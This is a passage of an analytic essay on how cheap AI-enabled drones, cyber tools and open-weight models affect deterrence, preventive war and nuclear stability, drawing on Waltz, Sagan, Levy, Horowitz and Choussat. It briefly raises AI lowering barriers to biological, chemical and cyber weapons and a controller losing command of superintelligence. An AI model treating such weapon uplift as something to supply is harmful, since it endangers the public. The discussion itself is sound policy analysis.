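Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls Sagan's debate with Waltz an unfair fight, because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. That is a good point about weapons that can destroy a city, but a drone that goes astray does far less harm. For cheap weapons, it matters more how often accidents happen and how often they lead to war.

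The National Interest's reviewer thought Sagan conceded too much, because if bad management is the only problem, well-managed nuclear weapons would keep the peace as Waltz claimed. But Waltz never made that claim about conventional weapons. In a debate with Sagan published as *A nuclear Iran* (Sagan, 2007), he said that the spread of conventional weapons "makes a great deal of difference", because an aggressor that gains conventional superiority is hard to contain or deter.

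### Choussat's argument about cheap weapons

Waltz counted nine nuclear states in *Waltz Responds*, although President Kennedy had speculated in 1963 that there might be 15 to 20 by 1975. Waltz attributed the low number to most countries feeling safe enough without the bomb. Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, gives more weight in *AI and Cheap Weapons* to the technical, financial and logistical barriers. Lower prices will change much more if most states could not afford such weapons than if they did not want them.

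Choussat says dangerous AI will spread by default because the systems keep getting cheaper. In a comment on the essay, Choussat plays down the danger that companies will release such models voluntarily and expects falling training costs to spread them anyway. Choussat compares this to cryptography, which governments controlled until cheap computing made it available to everyone.

Much of the essay concerns existing weapons that are hard to make mainly because they require expertise, which AI could supply. Choussat puts biological, chemical and cyber weapons in this group, but not nuclear weapons, which would still require enrichment plants and heavy industry. The main example is a wealthy Japanese cult whose biological and chemical programmes fell far short of its aims because its members did not understand what they were making. Easier access to biological and chemical weapons matters more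 for terrorism than for deterrence among states, since many governments already employ the relevant scientists and hold back for other reasons. Cyber weapons matter more for deterrence. Choussat expects attackers to have the advantage against old, neglected systems, including those that run power plants and communications, and a weaker state could use such attacks to coerce a stronger one.

The claims about new weapons bear more directly on states. One is that self-guiding drones will make jamming useless, which would raise the cost of defence further. Choussat also describes engineered organisms so destructive that they would threaten their makers, and suggests that a desperate government might still keep one as a last-resort deterrent. But creating one would take AI with superhuman research ability, so cheap AI does not yet pose this danger.

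Choussat's last group of claims concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human ability in every field. Whoever controlled it might dominate every rival or lose control of it. These claims matter for competition between the leading AI powers, but they have little bearing on what happens when a mid-sized state buys drones.

Choussat (2026) extended the argument to drones as weapons of mass destruction. On a battlefield, people still have to tell friend from enemy and pick out well-protected targets. A government threatening civilians indiscriminately would not need that judgement, so drones suited to mass killing may arrive before drones capable of precise attacks. The great powers would gain little from such weapons because they already have nuclear ones, but weaker states would gain a way to threaten a superpower. Choussat thinks these states would find drones a better deterrent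 than chemical weapons, which frighten more than they destroy and so invite escalation, or biological weapons, which endanger the state that uses them. Controls would be hard to enforce because drones have many legitimate uses and consist largely of consumer parts, which Russia has kept obtaining despite sanctions.

Much of this could also be used to argue Waltz's side. One reader of *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, the LessWrong version of the article, pointed out that such a fleet would suit retaliation better than aggression, because drones have been poor at projecting power but very good at denying an area to an enemy. Choussat replied that nuclear weapons can't take territory either, but we would still worry if they spread widely, because small regional conflicts could become extremely lethal wars.

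The disagreement is therefore largely quantitative. In *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, Choussat argues that mutual deterrence breaks down as more actors hold such weapons. If each holder independently has a 1 per cent chance of using them in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is just under 10 per cent with ten holders and almost 40 per cent with fifty. This assumes that the risk per holder stays the same as the weapons spread, but Waltz would expect it to fall because each new holder becomes harder to attack. It would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent for fifty holders to pose the same total risk as ten do at 1 per cent, and nobody has the data to say whether it would.

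Other readers doubted that the drones could reach their targets. One claimed that only one of the thousands of long-range drones launched at Israel in the previous year had succeeded. Another thought that building a big enough fleet would take a large and visible industrial effort. This would reduce the danger from small groups but also give a worried neighbour time to act.

### Preventive attack

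Levy argues in *Preventive War* that a state is most tempted to attack preventively when it expects a large, fast and permanent shift in power towards a rival that seems likely to exploit it, and when it has no good alternative, such as finding allies or buying arms of its own. For a limited strike, the state must also expect the attack to work and the rival to need years to rebuild.

Suppose a state is in a dispute worth 100 to it and would lose 30 by fighting, whether it wins or not. It has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 50. In five years its neighbour's drones will have cut that chance to 40 per cent, so a war then will be worth only 10. Continued peace is worth 70. If *q* is the chance that war comes later, waiting is worth 70 − 60*q*, which falls below 50 when *q* is more than one third. A government that thinks a later war is more likely than that has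 a reason to attack now.

Ordinary arms purchases have caused this fear before. In 1955 Czechoslovakia agreed to sell weapons to Egypt. Israel's leaders already believed that another war was coming, and according to Levy their failure to get arms from France or the United States strengthened the case for attacking. Israel went to war the following year. Levy does not think the preventive motive alone explains the war, but the episode shows that a delivery of conventional weapons can create that motive.

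The main reply is that drones are hard to eliminate with a preventive attack. Israel could bomb a single reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a single facility in Syria in 2007, but drones can come from many small workshops or from abroad, and their owner can replace them quickly. At its present rate of production, Ukraine could make 5,000 long-range drones in 17 days. If the neighbour in the example hid its drones well enough to cut the attacker's chance of winning today from 80 to 50 per cent, fighting now would be worth only 20. Attacking now would then make sense only if the attacker put the chance of a later war above five in six.

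The threatened state can also buy drones, and if both sides do, the balance between them may hardly change. But a state whose advantage lies in tanks, ships and aircraft may still lose that advantage when both sides have cheap drones.

Secrecy does not always protect a state. American leaders used fear of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a main justification for the 2003 invasion, although Iraq had no active nuclear programme. An attacker that cannot find the weapons may remove the government instead. But that means occupying the country, which Waltz and Eisenhower both stressed is difficult, and few states could manage it. Preventive attack therefore seems most likely when the spread of weapons is easy to see and slow enough to interrupt, for instance when a rival announces one large factory that will take three years to build.

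Levy also gives a reason why more armed states might mean fewer preventive wars. When there are several strong powers, a declining state can more easily find allies, and it has to worry that a costly war would leave it exposed to a third country. This counts against the idea that the wider spread of weapons always makes preventive war more tempting.

### Pressure to strike first

In June 1967 Egypt had more than twice as many bombers, fighter-bombers and interceptors as Israel, and President Nasser said publicly that Israel's fear of them deterred war. But Sagan writes that the Egyptian air force parked most of its aircraft wing tip to wing tip, which made a first strike easier. It also flew patrols at dawn, when it thought an Israeli attack most likely, and ended them at 7.30 every morning. The Israelis attacked at 7.45, while the aircraft were refuelling and the crews were at breakfast,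 and virtually destroyed the force within hours.

A weapon creates this pressure only if it is dangerous once launched and easy to destroy beforehand, and the enemy knows where it is. The pressure also depends on how many weapons each attacking weapon can destroy. Suppose a quarter of the attacking drones reach their targets, the rate Choussat gives for some types. If the enemy stores its drones ten to a container, each drone sent destroys 2.5 on average, so striking first improves the attacker's position. That average falls to 0.25 if the enemy hides its drones one by one, and the attacker then uses up its own force faster than the enemy's. When both sides rely on full containers in known places, each has a reason to strike first and knows that the other does too.

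Sagan's evidence suggests that armed forces may not scatter their drones, even though cheap drones are easy to scatter. Egypt could have dispersed its aircraft but did not, and armed forces generally prefer buying weapons to paying for protection. They may be more tempted to leave drones unprotected, because a strong shelter can cost more than the drones inside it.

Scattering weapons also makes them harder to control, since more junior officers have to look after them. To prevent nuclear accidents, Sagan recommended very small arsenals, with warheads stored apart from missiles and under civilian control. A drone force managed this way would be safer from misuse but slower to launch and perhaps easier to destroy. A government cannot fully guard against both misuse and attack, although it can accept more risk of misuse with drones than with nuclear weapons.

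Cheap drones may create more first-strike pressure by threatening other weapons than by being targets themselves. A state that keeps a few dozen expensive aircraft on open runways is about as vulnerable as Egypt was, and its neighbour no longer needs an advanced air force to destroy them. In a crisis, the state may want to use its aircraft before it loses them. Shelters and dispersal would help here too, if the state prepares them before the crisis.

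### Decisions at machine speed

Nuclear rivals have had less and less time to judge whether an attack is real. According to Sagan, the superpowers had many hours in the age of bombers, about 30 minutes once they had intercontinental missiles, and less than ten when submarines began to patrol near their coasts. They had years of practice before warning times became that short, whereas neighbours with nuclear weapons start with very little warning. Some fear that AI software will detect a threat and respond before anyone can check whether it is real. In the Tampa incident, officers discovered the error only after the expected explosion did not happen, and by then an automatic response might already have begun.

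A standing order can be dangerous for the same reason. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein authorised certain commanders to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. A loss of communications could have led them to believe this. During the war, American aircraft bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that both the Soviet Union and Israel contacted Washington about it. Software that follows a fixed rule could likewise misclassify an accident or a conventional strike as something worse, and it would leave less time for a person to intervene.

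Machine speed can destabilise deterrence only if the software has authority to attack, or if people must approve its choices too quickly to examine them. Waiting must also put a country at a disadvantage. Most drones in Ukraine do not yet meet the first condition. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that people still control most of them remotely and that the drones do not really cooperate with one another. He expects cooperating swarms to arrive over the next several decades. But Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that a "human in the loop" may now be someone who presses a button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why.

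Long-range drones are also slow. One flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes 100 minutes to cover 300 kilometres, far longer than a missile. The danger is therefore greater where opposing forces are close together, as on a disputed border, or in cyber operations. Scharre considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic and recommends "circuit breakers" instead. Survivable forces would also help, because a government that can withstand a first strike has time to find out what happened.

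### Wars that cost fewer lives

Voters and soldiers' families often restrain a government from starting a war. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons weaken this restraint by replacing soldiers. A strong state could attack a weak one with few deaths on its own side and therefore little protest at home. Two equally strong states might allow themselves small clashes that could grow into a larger war. None of this requires superhuman AI. Better weapons make the problem worse, even if they kill fewer civilians. If such weapons halved the deaths in each war but made wars three times as frequent, total deaths would rise by half.

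The argument works only if the weapons replace soldiers, the attacking government cares about losing soldiers, and the victim cannot hurt the attacker in some other way. As the weapons spread, the last condition becomes less likely to hold. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect weak states without autonomous weapons to turn to terrorism and assassination to deter or retaliate. But they also consider the global availability of these weapons inevitable, and cite a count of at least 24 models of loitering munition, a one-way attack drone that can search for its target, across 16 countries. A weak state with its own long-range drones could strike the attacker's cities or industry, so the attacker's public would not escape the war. The danger that strong states will attack weak ones with little harm to themselves is therefore greatest while only some states have the weapons.

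Drones have not kept casualties low in the war in Ukraine. Choussat attributes 80 per cent of the war's casualties to them. A defender's drones can kill the troops an invader needs to hold ground. Low casualties therefore explain raids, long-range strikes and border clashes better than they explain attempts at conquest.

For rivals of similar strength, the main counterargument is that losing a drone leaves a government with no deaths to avenge, which makes it easier to stop after the first exchange. Whether this outweighs the greater ease of starting a conflict depends on how often leaders stop before it escalates. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would instead require armed forces to keep a substantial number of people on the battlefield, so that the risk of casualties discourages war, but a government that buys drones to spare its soldiers has reason to refuse.

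## The case that the effect depends on nuclear forces and on how states use AI

The third position, unlike the other two, is that the spread of cheap weapons has no fixed effect on deterrence, because the same weapon can stabilise one rivalry and destabilise another. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reached a similar conclusion about AI in a study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It found that using AI in an attack does not by itself raise or lower the threshold for nuclear war, which depends on the attack's actual effects.

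Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's policy office for emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, makes the fullest case for this position in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. He writes mainly about AI inside nuclear systems, such as software that detects missile launches. Cheap drones matter to his argument because AI may speed up conventional war so much that a nuclear-armed government fears it will lose before it can make a considered decision.

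### Confidence in retaliation

A government that is sure it could retaliate after any attack does not have to act quickly. Even if an enemy destroys part of its forces within minutes, its submarines can respond days later. Such a government gains little by handing decisions to software that might make a mistake, so Horowitz expects it to keep people in charge.

A government without that assurance may fear decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off from their weapons. It might respond with launch on warning, firing when sensors report an attack but before anything lands. It might also choose pre-delegation, authorising commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Both policies make retaliation more certain but also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

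Horowitz said in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026), an interview about the article, that a conventionally armed enemy fighting at machine speed could be enough to create this fear. He worries much more about North Korea than about the United States, and the article also mentions Pakistan. By this logic, a state of modest means could unsettle a nuclear-armed neighbour just by buying drones that could find and reach the neighbour's leaders or missiles.

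Horowitz argues that autocracies have a further reason to automate, because autocrats often distrust their own officers and software reduces the number of people who could disobey an order. But leaders of every kind like to have the final say, and an automatic launch system would take it from them. He thinks the desire for control has mostly prevailed so far.

### Trust that runs ahead and falls behind

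Horowitz's other variable is how well people's beliefs about a technology match its performance. In what he calls the automation bias period, they trust it too much. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft after relying on a system that misidentified them. Accidents and disappointments can then produce a trust gap, in which the technology keeps improving but users still doubt it. Union generals in the American Civil War, for example, preferred muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. Experience eventually brings calibration, when beliefs roughly match performance.

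The danger of too much trust is clearest when a government must decide whether an attack is on its way. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on any day of a crisis is one in 1,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks but also gives a false alarm on one day in 100. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 per cent. Officers who believe false alarms happen on one day in 10,000 would put that chance at about 91 per cent, and might recommend launching at once. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was a malfunction. Horowitz fears that someone who trusted the machine more would have passed the warning on.

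During a trust gap, officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed another sensor's false alarm. But Horowitz adds that slight distrust of a good system can be useful because it makes people check.

Trust also affects a decision to start a conventional war. Suppose again that an attacker values its prize at 100 and would lose 30 by fighting, so attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 30 per cent. If new AI-guided drones give it a 25 per cent chance but its generals believe it is 45, it attacks and on average loses 5. Some years later, better drones raise the real chance to 40 per cent, but the generals remember the earlier failures, estimate 25 and don't attack. Once they judge the drones correctly, they attack. Calibrated trust therefore prevents wars that begin by mistake, which is what Horowitz means by strategic stability, but it doesn't prevent wars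 that a government expects to win with acceptable losses.

The effects reverse when the drones belong to the defender. An attacker that overrates them may call off an invasion that would have succeeded. During a trust gap, the drones might cut the attacker's chance of success to 20 per cent while its generals still believe it is 40 per cent, so they attack. A small state's drones could fail to deter an invasion just when they have become good enough to defeat one.

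Users can also be at different stages at the same time. In earlier research with Lauren Kahn, Horowitz found that people who knew nothing about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and those who knew more judged it more accurately. If AI weapons spread quickly, many of their new owners will know only a little about AI.

### Lonergan's conditions

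Lonergan also rejects any single answer, but she starts from what deterrence requires. Each of the conditions she takes from Schelling can become easier or harder to meet with AI:

- **Communication.** AI makes a threat harder to convey, because outsiders cannot see what the software can do, and a state that demonstrates it may give away secrets.
- **Costs and benefits.** AI could help a defender judge what the adversary values by processing more intelligence, if the data and algorithms are reliable. But uncertainty about how AI will perform in war makes it harder for both sides to estimate what an attack would cost.
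- **Credibility.** Autonomous weapons and faster attacks can make a threat more believable, because the adversary has less chance of stopping them.
- **Reassurance.** Autonomy and speed make it harder to promise the adversary safety if it holds back, since it may doubt that anyone could call off an attack in time.

The last two conditions conflict, because a threat that is hard to stop is also hard to withdraw. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes threats more credible, using British members of parliament and two samples of the public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Russia warned NATO countries not to help in certain ways. The results were not consistent, but all three experiments gave some evidence that people found a nuclear threat more credible, or were more willing to give in to it, if a machine would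 carry it out. The public also supported military spending more after an automated threat than after a vague one. A state that automates its threats might therefore win a crisis but provoke an arms race. Real governments may react differently from people answering a survey, and the experiments did not cover drones.

### The same drones in three states

Suppose three states, each facing a stronger neighbour, each buy 5,000 long-range, AI-guided drones. The first state has nuclear missiles on submarines that its neighbour cannot find. The second has a few nuclear missiles at sites that its neighbour might be able to destroy. The third has no nuclear weapons.

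The state with submarines already has a strong deterrent against invasion, so the drones add little there. They are more useful against smaller provocations, where a nuclear threat would not be believable. This state can wait before using the drones, which makes it easier to reassure the neighbour. But it may also use them more freely, because it expects fear of nuclear war to keep a clash limited. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that the paradox may explain the war in Ukraine, where Russia and the West have done each other serious harm without using nuclear weapons. For this state, the drones probably make small clashes more likely and nuclear war only slightly more likely.

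The state with vulnerable missiles has more to gain and more to lose from drones. If its drones can stop an invasion, its leaders may not have to consider using nuclear weapons early in a war. But if the drones share bases, radars or communications with the missiles, a conventional strike on the drones may look like the start of an attack on the nuclear force. The neighbour can buy drones too, and might gamble that a non-nuclear strike on nuclear weapons would not provoke a nuclear response. Horowitz's argument implies that the state with vulnerable missiles will be the most tempted by launch on warning. It could reduce the danger by keeping its drones and missiles apart, although a poor state may struggle to pay for separate bases and networks.

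The state without nuclear weapons cannot start a nuclear war by mistake, but it has no other deterrent if its drones fail. It has to show the neighbour enough of the drone force to make the threat credible without showing how to defeat it. Until the force is ready, the neighbour can attack without fearing nuclear retaliation, so a preventive attack is probably most tempting against this kind of state. Horowitz's reasoning extends to such states, although he did not write about them. A government whose drones are well hidden can take time to confirm an attack, but one that keeps them in a few known depots has a reason to let software launch them at the first warning, and an error could then start a conventional war.

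The comparison supports the claim that price alone does not determine the effect, but it is weak because only nine states have nuclear weapons. Most buyers of cheap drones belong to the third group, where differences in the security of nuclear forces cannot explain why some purchases cause wars and others prevent them. Two other factors would have to explain the difference: whether the drones can survive an attack, and whether the buyer's rivals or allies have nuclear weapons.

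### What would count against the argument

Critics can object that a theory with so many conditions can explain any outcome after the fact. Its defenders can blame a bad outcome in a crisis on a state's excessive trust in its software or doubts about its nuclear forces, and credit a good one to confidence in those forces and well-calibrated trust in the software. Horowitz calls his model of the stages "notional" and gives no way to date them.

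His claim about nuclear forces still suggests that states with the most vulnerable forces should be the first to automate warning and launch decisions or adopt faster launch rules, and that they should lose interest as their forces become safer. It would be evidence against the claim if the United States delegated launch decisions first, or if North Korea and Pakistan changed nothing despite facing ever faster conventional threats for many years. To test the claim about trust, researchers could ask crews how accurate their systems are and compare the answers with test results. Dangerous errors should be most common where crews overestimate that accuracy.

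The first test requires ranking the states in advance, without considering how they use AI. Horowitz's treatment of Russia shows why. Russia has a huge arsenal but has shown more interest in automation than the other major nuclear powers. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for passing on launch authority if an attack silenced the leadership, and Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-armed underwater vehicle. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest in uncrewed weapons to its conventional weakness. He also said in the interview that perhaps only the United States has a reliable second-strike capability. If so, nearly every nuclear state counts as vulnerable, and the theory cannot explain the differences among them. North Korea would not settle the matter either, because it is both vulnerable and autocratic, and Horowitz gives separate reasons why each kind of state might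 automate.

We can learn little from states' public positions so far. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. China's promise seems to count against the theory, because Horowitz thinks that China has long worried about an American first strike. But launch on warning and pre-delegation can both be consistent with human control, so the promise does little to constrain China. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution demanding human control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Mennesson and Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, report that the United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. The votes do not match how secure each state's nuclear forces are, but they may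 not reflect plans for AI either. The three Western powers objected that the text left out AI's possible benefits, and Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the issue first.

The evidence from American practice is mixed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's plan for AI-assisted command across its forces includes connecting nuclear command and communications. That does not put software in charge of a launch, and Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence. But Horowitz conceded in the interview that many small, fairly reliable additions of AI could interact in ways that nobody can measure. If that is the main danger, confidence in retaliation offers less protection than he expects.

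Horowitz writes that "we lack the evidence to make an empirical assessment", because states have only begun to bring AI into the nuclear domain. His argument is best read as a forecast supported by plausible reasons, and it is stronger for nuclear-armed states than for the many others that are buying drones.

### Confidence-building measures

If the danger lies in how states use AI, they may be able to reduce it without stopping the spread of AI. Horowitz recommends confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid a war neither wants. These measures include exchanging information, inviting observers, agreeing on rules for military encounters and limiting some operations. He doubts that a verifiable treaty is possible, because few governments would let a rival inspect the software in their nuclear systems.

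Negotiations on binding rules have also made little progress. About 100 countries backed regulation of autonomous weapons at UN talks in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), the countries agreed to continue negotiating.

Horowitz's proposals include a shared commitment to human control of nuclear launches and an "autonomous incidents agreement", modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Under the agreement, states would share information about autonomous systems they deploy and tell each other about accidents. If a drone strayed across a border, its owner could explain what had happened before the neighbour responded. Horowitz thinks the 1972 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. A software error is also harder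 to prove than a navigational one, and an attacker could claim that its first strike was an accident.

Washington and Beijing have begun to try something similar. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article reports that a false, AI-generated intelligence report had nearly started a war between them that spring. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin object in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that AI companies do not currently give either government the information such a channel would need. This gap is serious for accidents in commercial systems, but less so for a stray military drone, which the armed forces operating it could report.

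In November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) said only that AI should remain under human control.

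Horowitz recognises that the states with the least secure nuclear forces may be the least willing to give up automatic launch. Sharing information might also expose a weapon's weaknesses or help a rival improve its own. He suggests starting with safety techniques that do not make weapons more effective, but admits it is unclear how this would work technically. Notifying a neighbour about stray drones is less demanding because it requires a working telephone line and some trust in the caller, but no software inspections.

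## How soon other states get AI that was once at the frontier

How fast military AI spreads matters to every side of this dispute. Waltz wanted dangerous weapons to spread slowly so that governments could learn to live with them, and a government weighing a preventive attack needs time to act before its rival is ready. Any state can now download AI models that trail the best commercial ones by a few months. Adapting such a model for military use takes much longer, and for some kinds of weapon only a few rich states are trying.

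### Why a fixed level of ability gets cheaper

In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Meanwhile the most advanced systems became far more expensive to train. The American company OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020, and reportedly up to $100 million to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

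*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains both trends with a simple model. A developer spends a sum *i* on computing. The price of chips determines how many operations the money buys, *b* = *h*(*i*), and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance those operations produce, *p* = *a*(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)). Cheaper chips raise *h* and better algorithms raise *a*, so the same money buys more performance each year.

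A developer can use this gain to match last year's performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, or to get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The gain lets newcomers in, but the biggest spenders stay ahead because they can use it to build better models. The leaders have also kept raising their budgets, so frontier models keep getting more expensive even as older ones become cheaper to match.

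Suppose a training run costs $100 million today and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. After four years, matching it would cost $100 million divided by 3⁴, or about $1.2 million.

The real rate seems to be somewhat faster. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years, a gain of 1.4 times a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing needed for the ImageNet task every nine months, a gain of 2.5 times a year. Multiplying these gains gives 3.6 times a year, which would bring the cost down to about $620,000 after four years. Actual prices have fallen at similar rates. The 200-fold fall in the ImageNet example equals 3.8 times a year. Mosaic said in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the original price, which equals 3.2 times a year. For language models, Felix Choussat uses three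 times a year for algorithms alone, or 4.2 with cheaper chips included. These rates put the cost after four years between roughly $300,000 and $1 million.

The exact rate makes little difference to a government. With $10 million to spend, it would wait 2.1 years for the $100 million model if the cost fell 3-fold each year, and 1.6 years if it fell 4.2-fold.

Secrecy could slow the newcomers more. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. The leading companies may therefore be improving faster than anyone outside them can. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary on figures the company published in November 2026, quotes a staff member of the AI evaluation group METR on the recent acceleration in AI research. The staff member, writing in a personal capacity, thinks more efficient use of computing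 accounts for a very large part of it.

A state that trained its own models would fall far behind. If a leading company spends $100 million on a model, and the cost of matching that model falls to a third each year, a state with $1 million needs 4.2 years to match it. If the company doubles its budget every year and the state's stays the same, the lag will grow to 6.1 years for the model that the company trains three years from now. Pilz and colleagues also acknowledge that large training runs take skilled engineers, whom many states lack.

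Newcomers can catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy by the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain. Steering a drone into a vehicle that an operator has already chosen is probably similar, since a more advanced model adds little once the drone reliably hits. The ceiling matters less where one side's software competes directly with the other's. Pilz and colleagues give the example of automated trading, where a tiny advantage in speed can win most of the profit. An attack on a well-defended computer network may work the same way.

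### Choussat's projection

In 2025 Choussat applied this reasoning to an AI that could give expert advice in any science, including biology relevant to weapons. Choussat started from Barnett and Besiroglu's (2023) estimate that training such a system would take 10³⁵ operations, about ten billion times as many as GPT-4. They based this estimate on how much text a judge would need to read to tell the AI's scientific papers from a human expert's. The more text the judge needs, the closer the AI is to the expert. Barnett and Besiroglu used known relationships between computing and prediction errors to estimate how much training would make the two practically indistinguishable.

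Choussat took a $5,000 chip in 2023 as the baseline and assumed that hardware would keep improving at its past rate. For algorithms, Choussat started from a threefold efficiency gain each year and reduced it by about a third, because some advances help only one kind of AI. Under these assumptions, a dollar would buy roughly three times as much useful computing each year. Progress would slow around 2040, with total gains of at most 250-fold from hardware and 10,000-fold from algorithms. Choussat concluded that a leading company could afford the training run by the early 2030s and that the price would fall below $10 million by the end of that decade.

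These figures are inconsistent if the system needs 10³⁵ operations. At ten billion times the reported cost of GPT-4, it would cost a billion billion dollars. The largest gains that Choussat allows multiply to 2.5 million, which would reduce the cost only to $400 billion. GPT-4's cost is a rough guide, but even if it overstated the price of computing a hundredfold, the result would still be $4 billion. The projection therefore works only if the system needs far fewer operations. Choussat does call 10³⁵ an upper bound, because human scientists learn without reading billions of papers and better algorithms should also need fewer examples. That is reasonable, but the dates then depend on a guess about how many fewer, so the evidence for them is weak even though there is good evidence that costs are falling.

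### Downloading a model instead of training one

Most states will not have to train advanced models because companies, most of them Chinese, give them away. How soon these states get a given ability therefore depends on how long it takes for an open-weight model to match the first closed model that had it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this delay using an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

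The lag is longer in cyber operations. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of cyber ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and the best closed models had reached its score six to seven months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for technically minded beginners to problems for people with ten years' experience. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got about as far as a closed model almost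 seven months older. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But no one was defending the simulated networks, and the institute treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen. If open-weight models trail by six to seven months, they would match those two in October or November, but AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the advances. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cyber operations than the strongest closed American models.

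A model can be only slightly behind the frontier in general capability but much further behind in military capability. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index, the smallest gap recorded in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. But on the British institute's simulated company network, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not the best available at the time.

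The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, probably because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. *On Kimi K3* suggests that the model's test scores overstate its ability, and puts it at least four months behind the frontier and more likely six. Three months is therefore near the bottom of the plausible range for general ability. *On Kimi K3* also points out that more progress now happens each month, so a lag that is shorter in months may still contain as much progress as before.

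The lag could also grow. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and American companies have improved their defences against distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one). Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that these measures could increase the lag to nine months.

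A state can also steal a model or wait for someone else to leak it. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within a week someone had posted it on a public forum. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) combines such routes by assuming that each has a constant chance of succeeding at any moment and that none affects the others, so their rates add up. For example, if theft alone would take four years on average, development at home four years, and a foreign release one year, the rates are 0.25, 0.25 and 1 per year. They sum to 1.5, which gives an average wait of eight months. Perfect protection against theft would lengthen the wait only to about ten months, while an end to foreign releases would lengthen it to two years.

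The assumption of independence is doubtful because a shortage of chips could delay both development at home and releases abroad. Even so, the example suggests that a few Chinese companies' decisions about what to release now affect other states' access more than the falling price of training does. Those companies could stop releasing new models, although anyone who had already downloaded the earlier ones would still have them.

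### Running it

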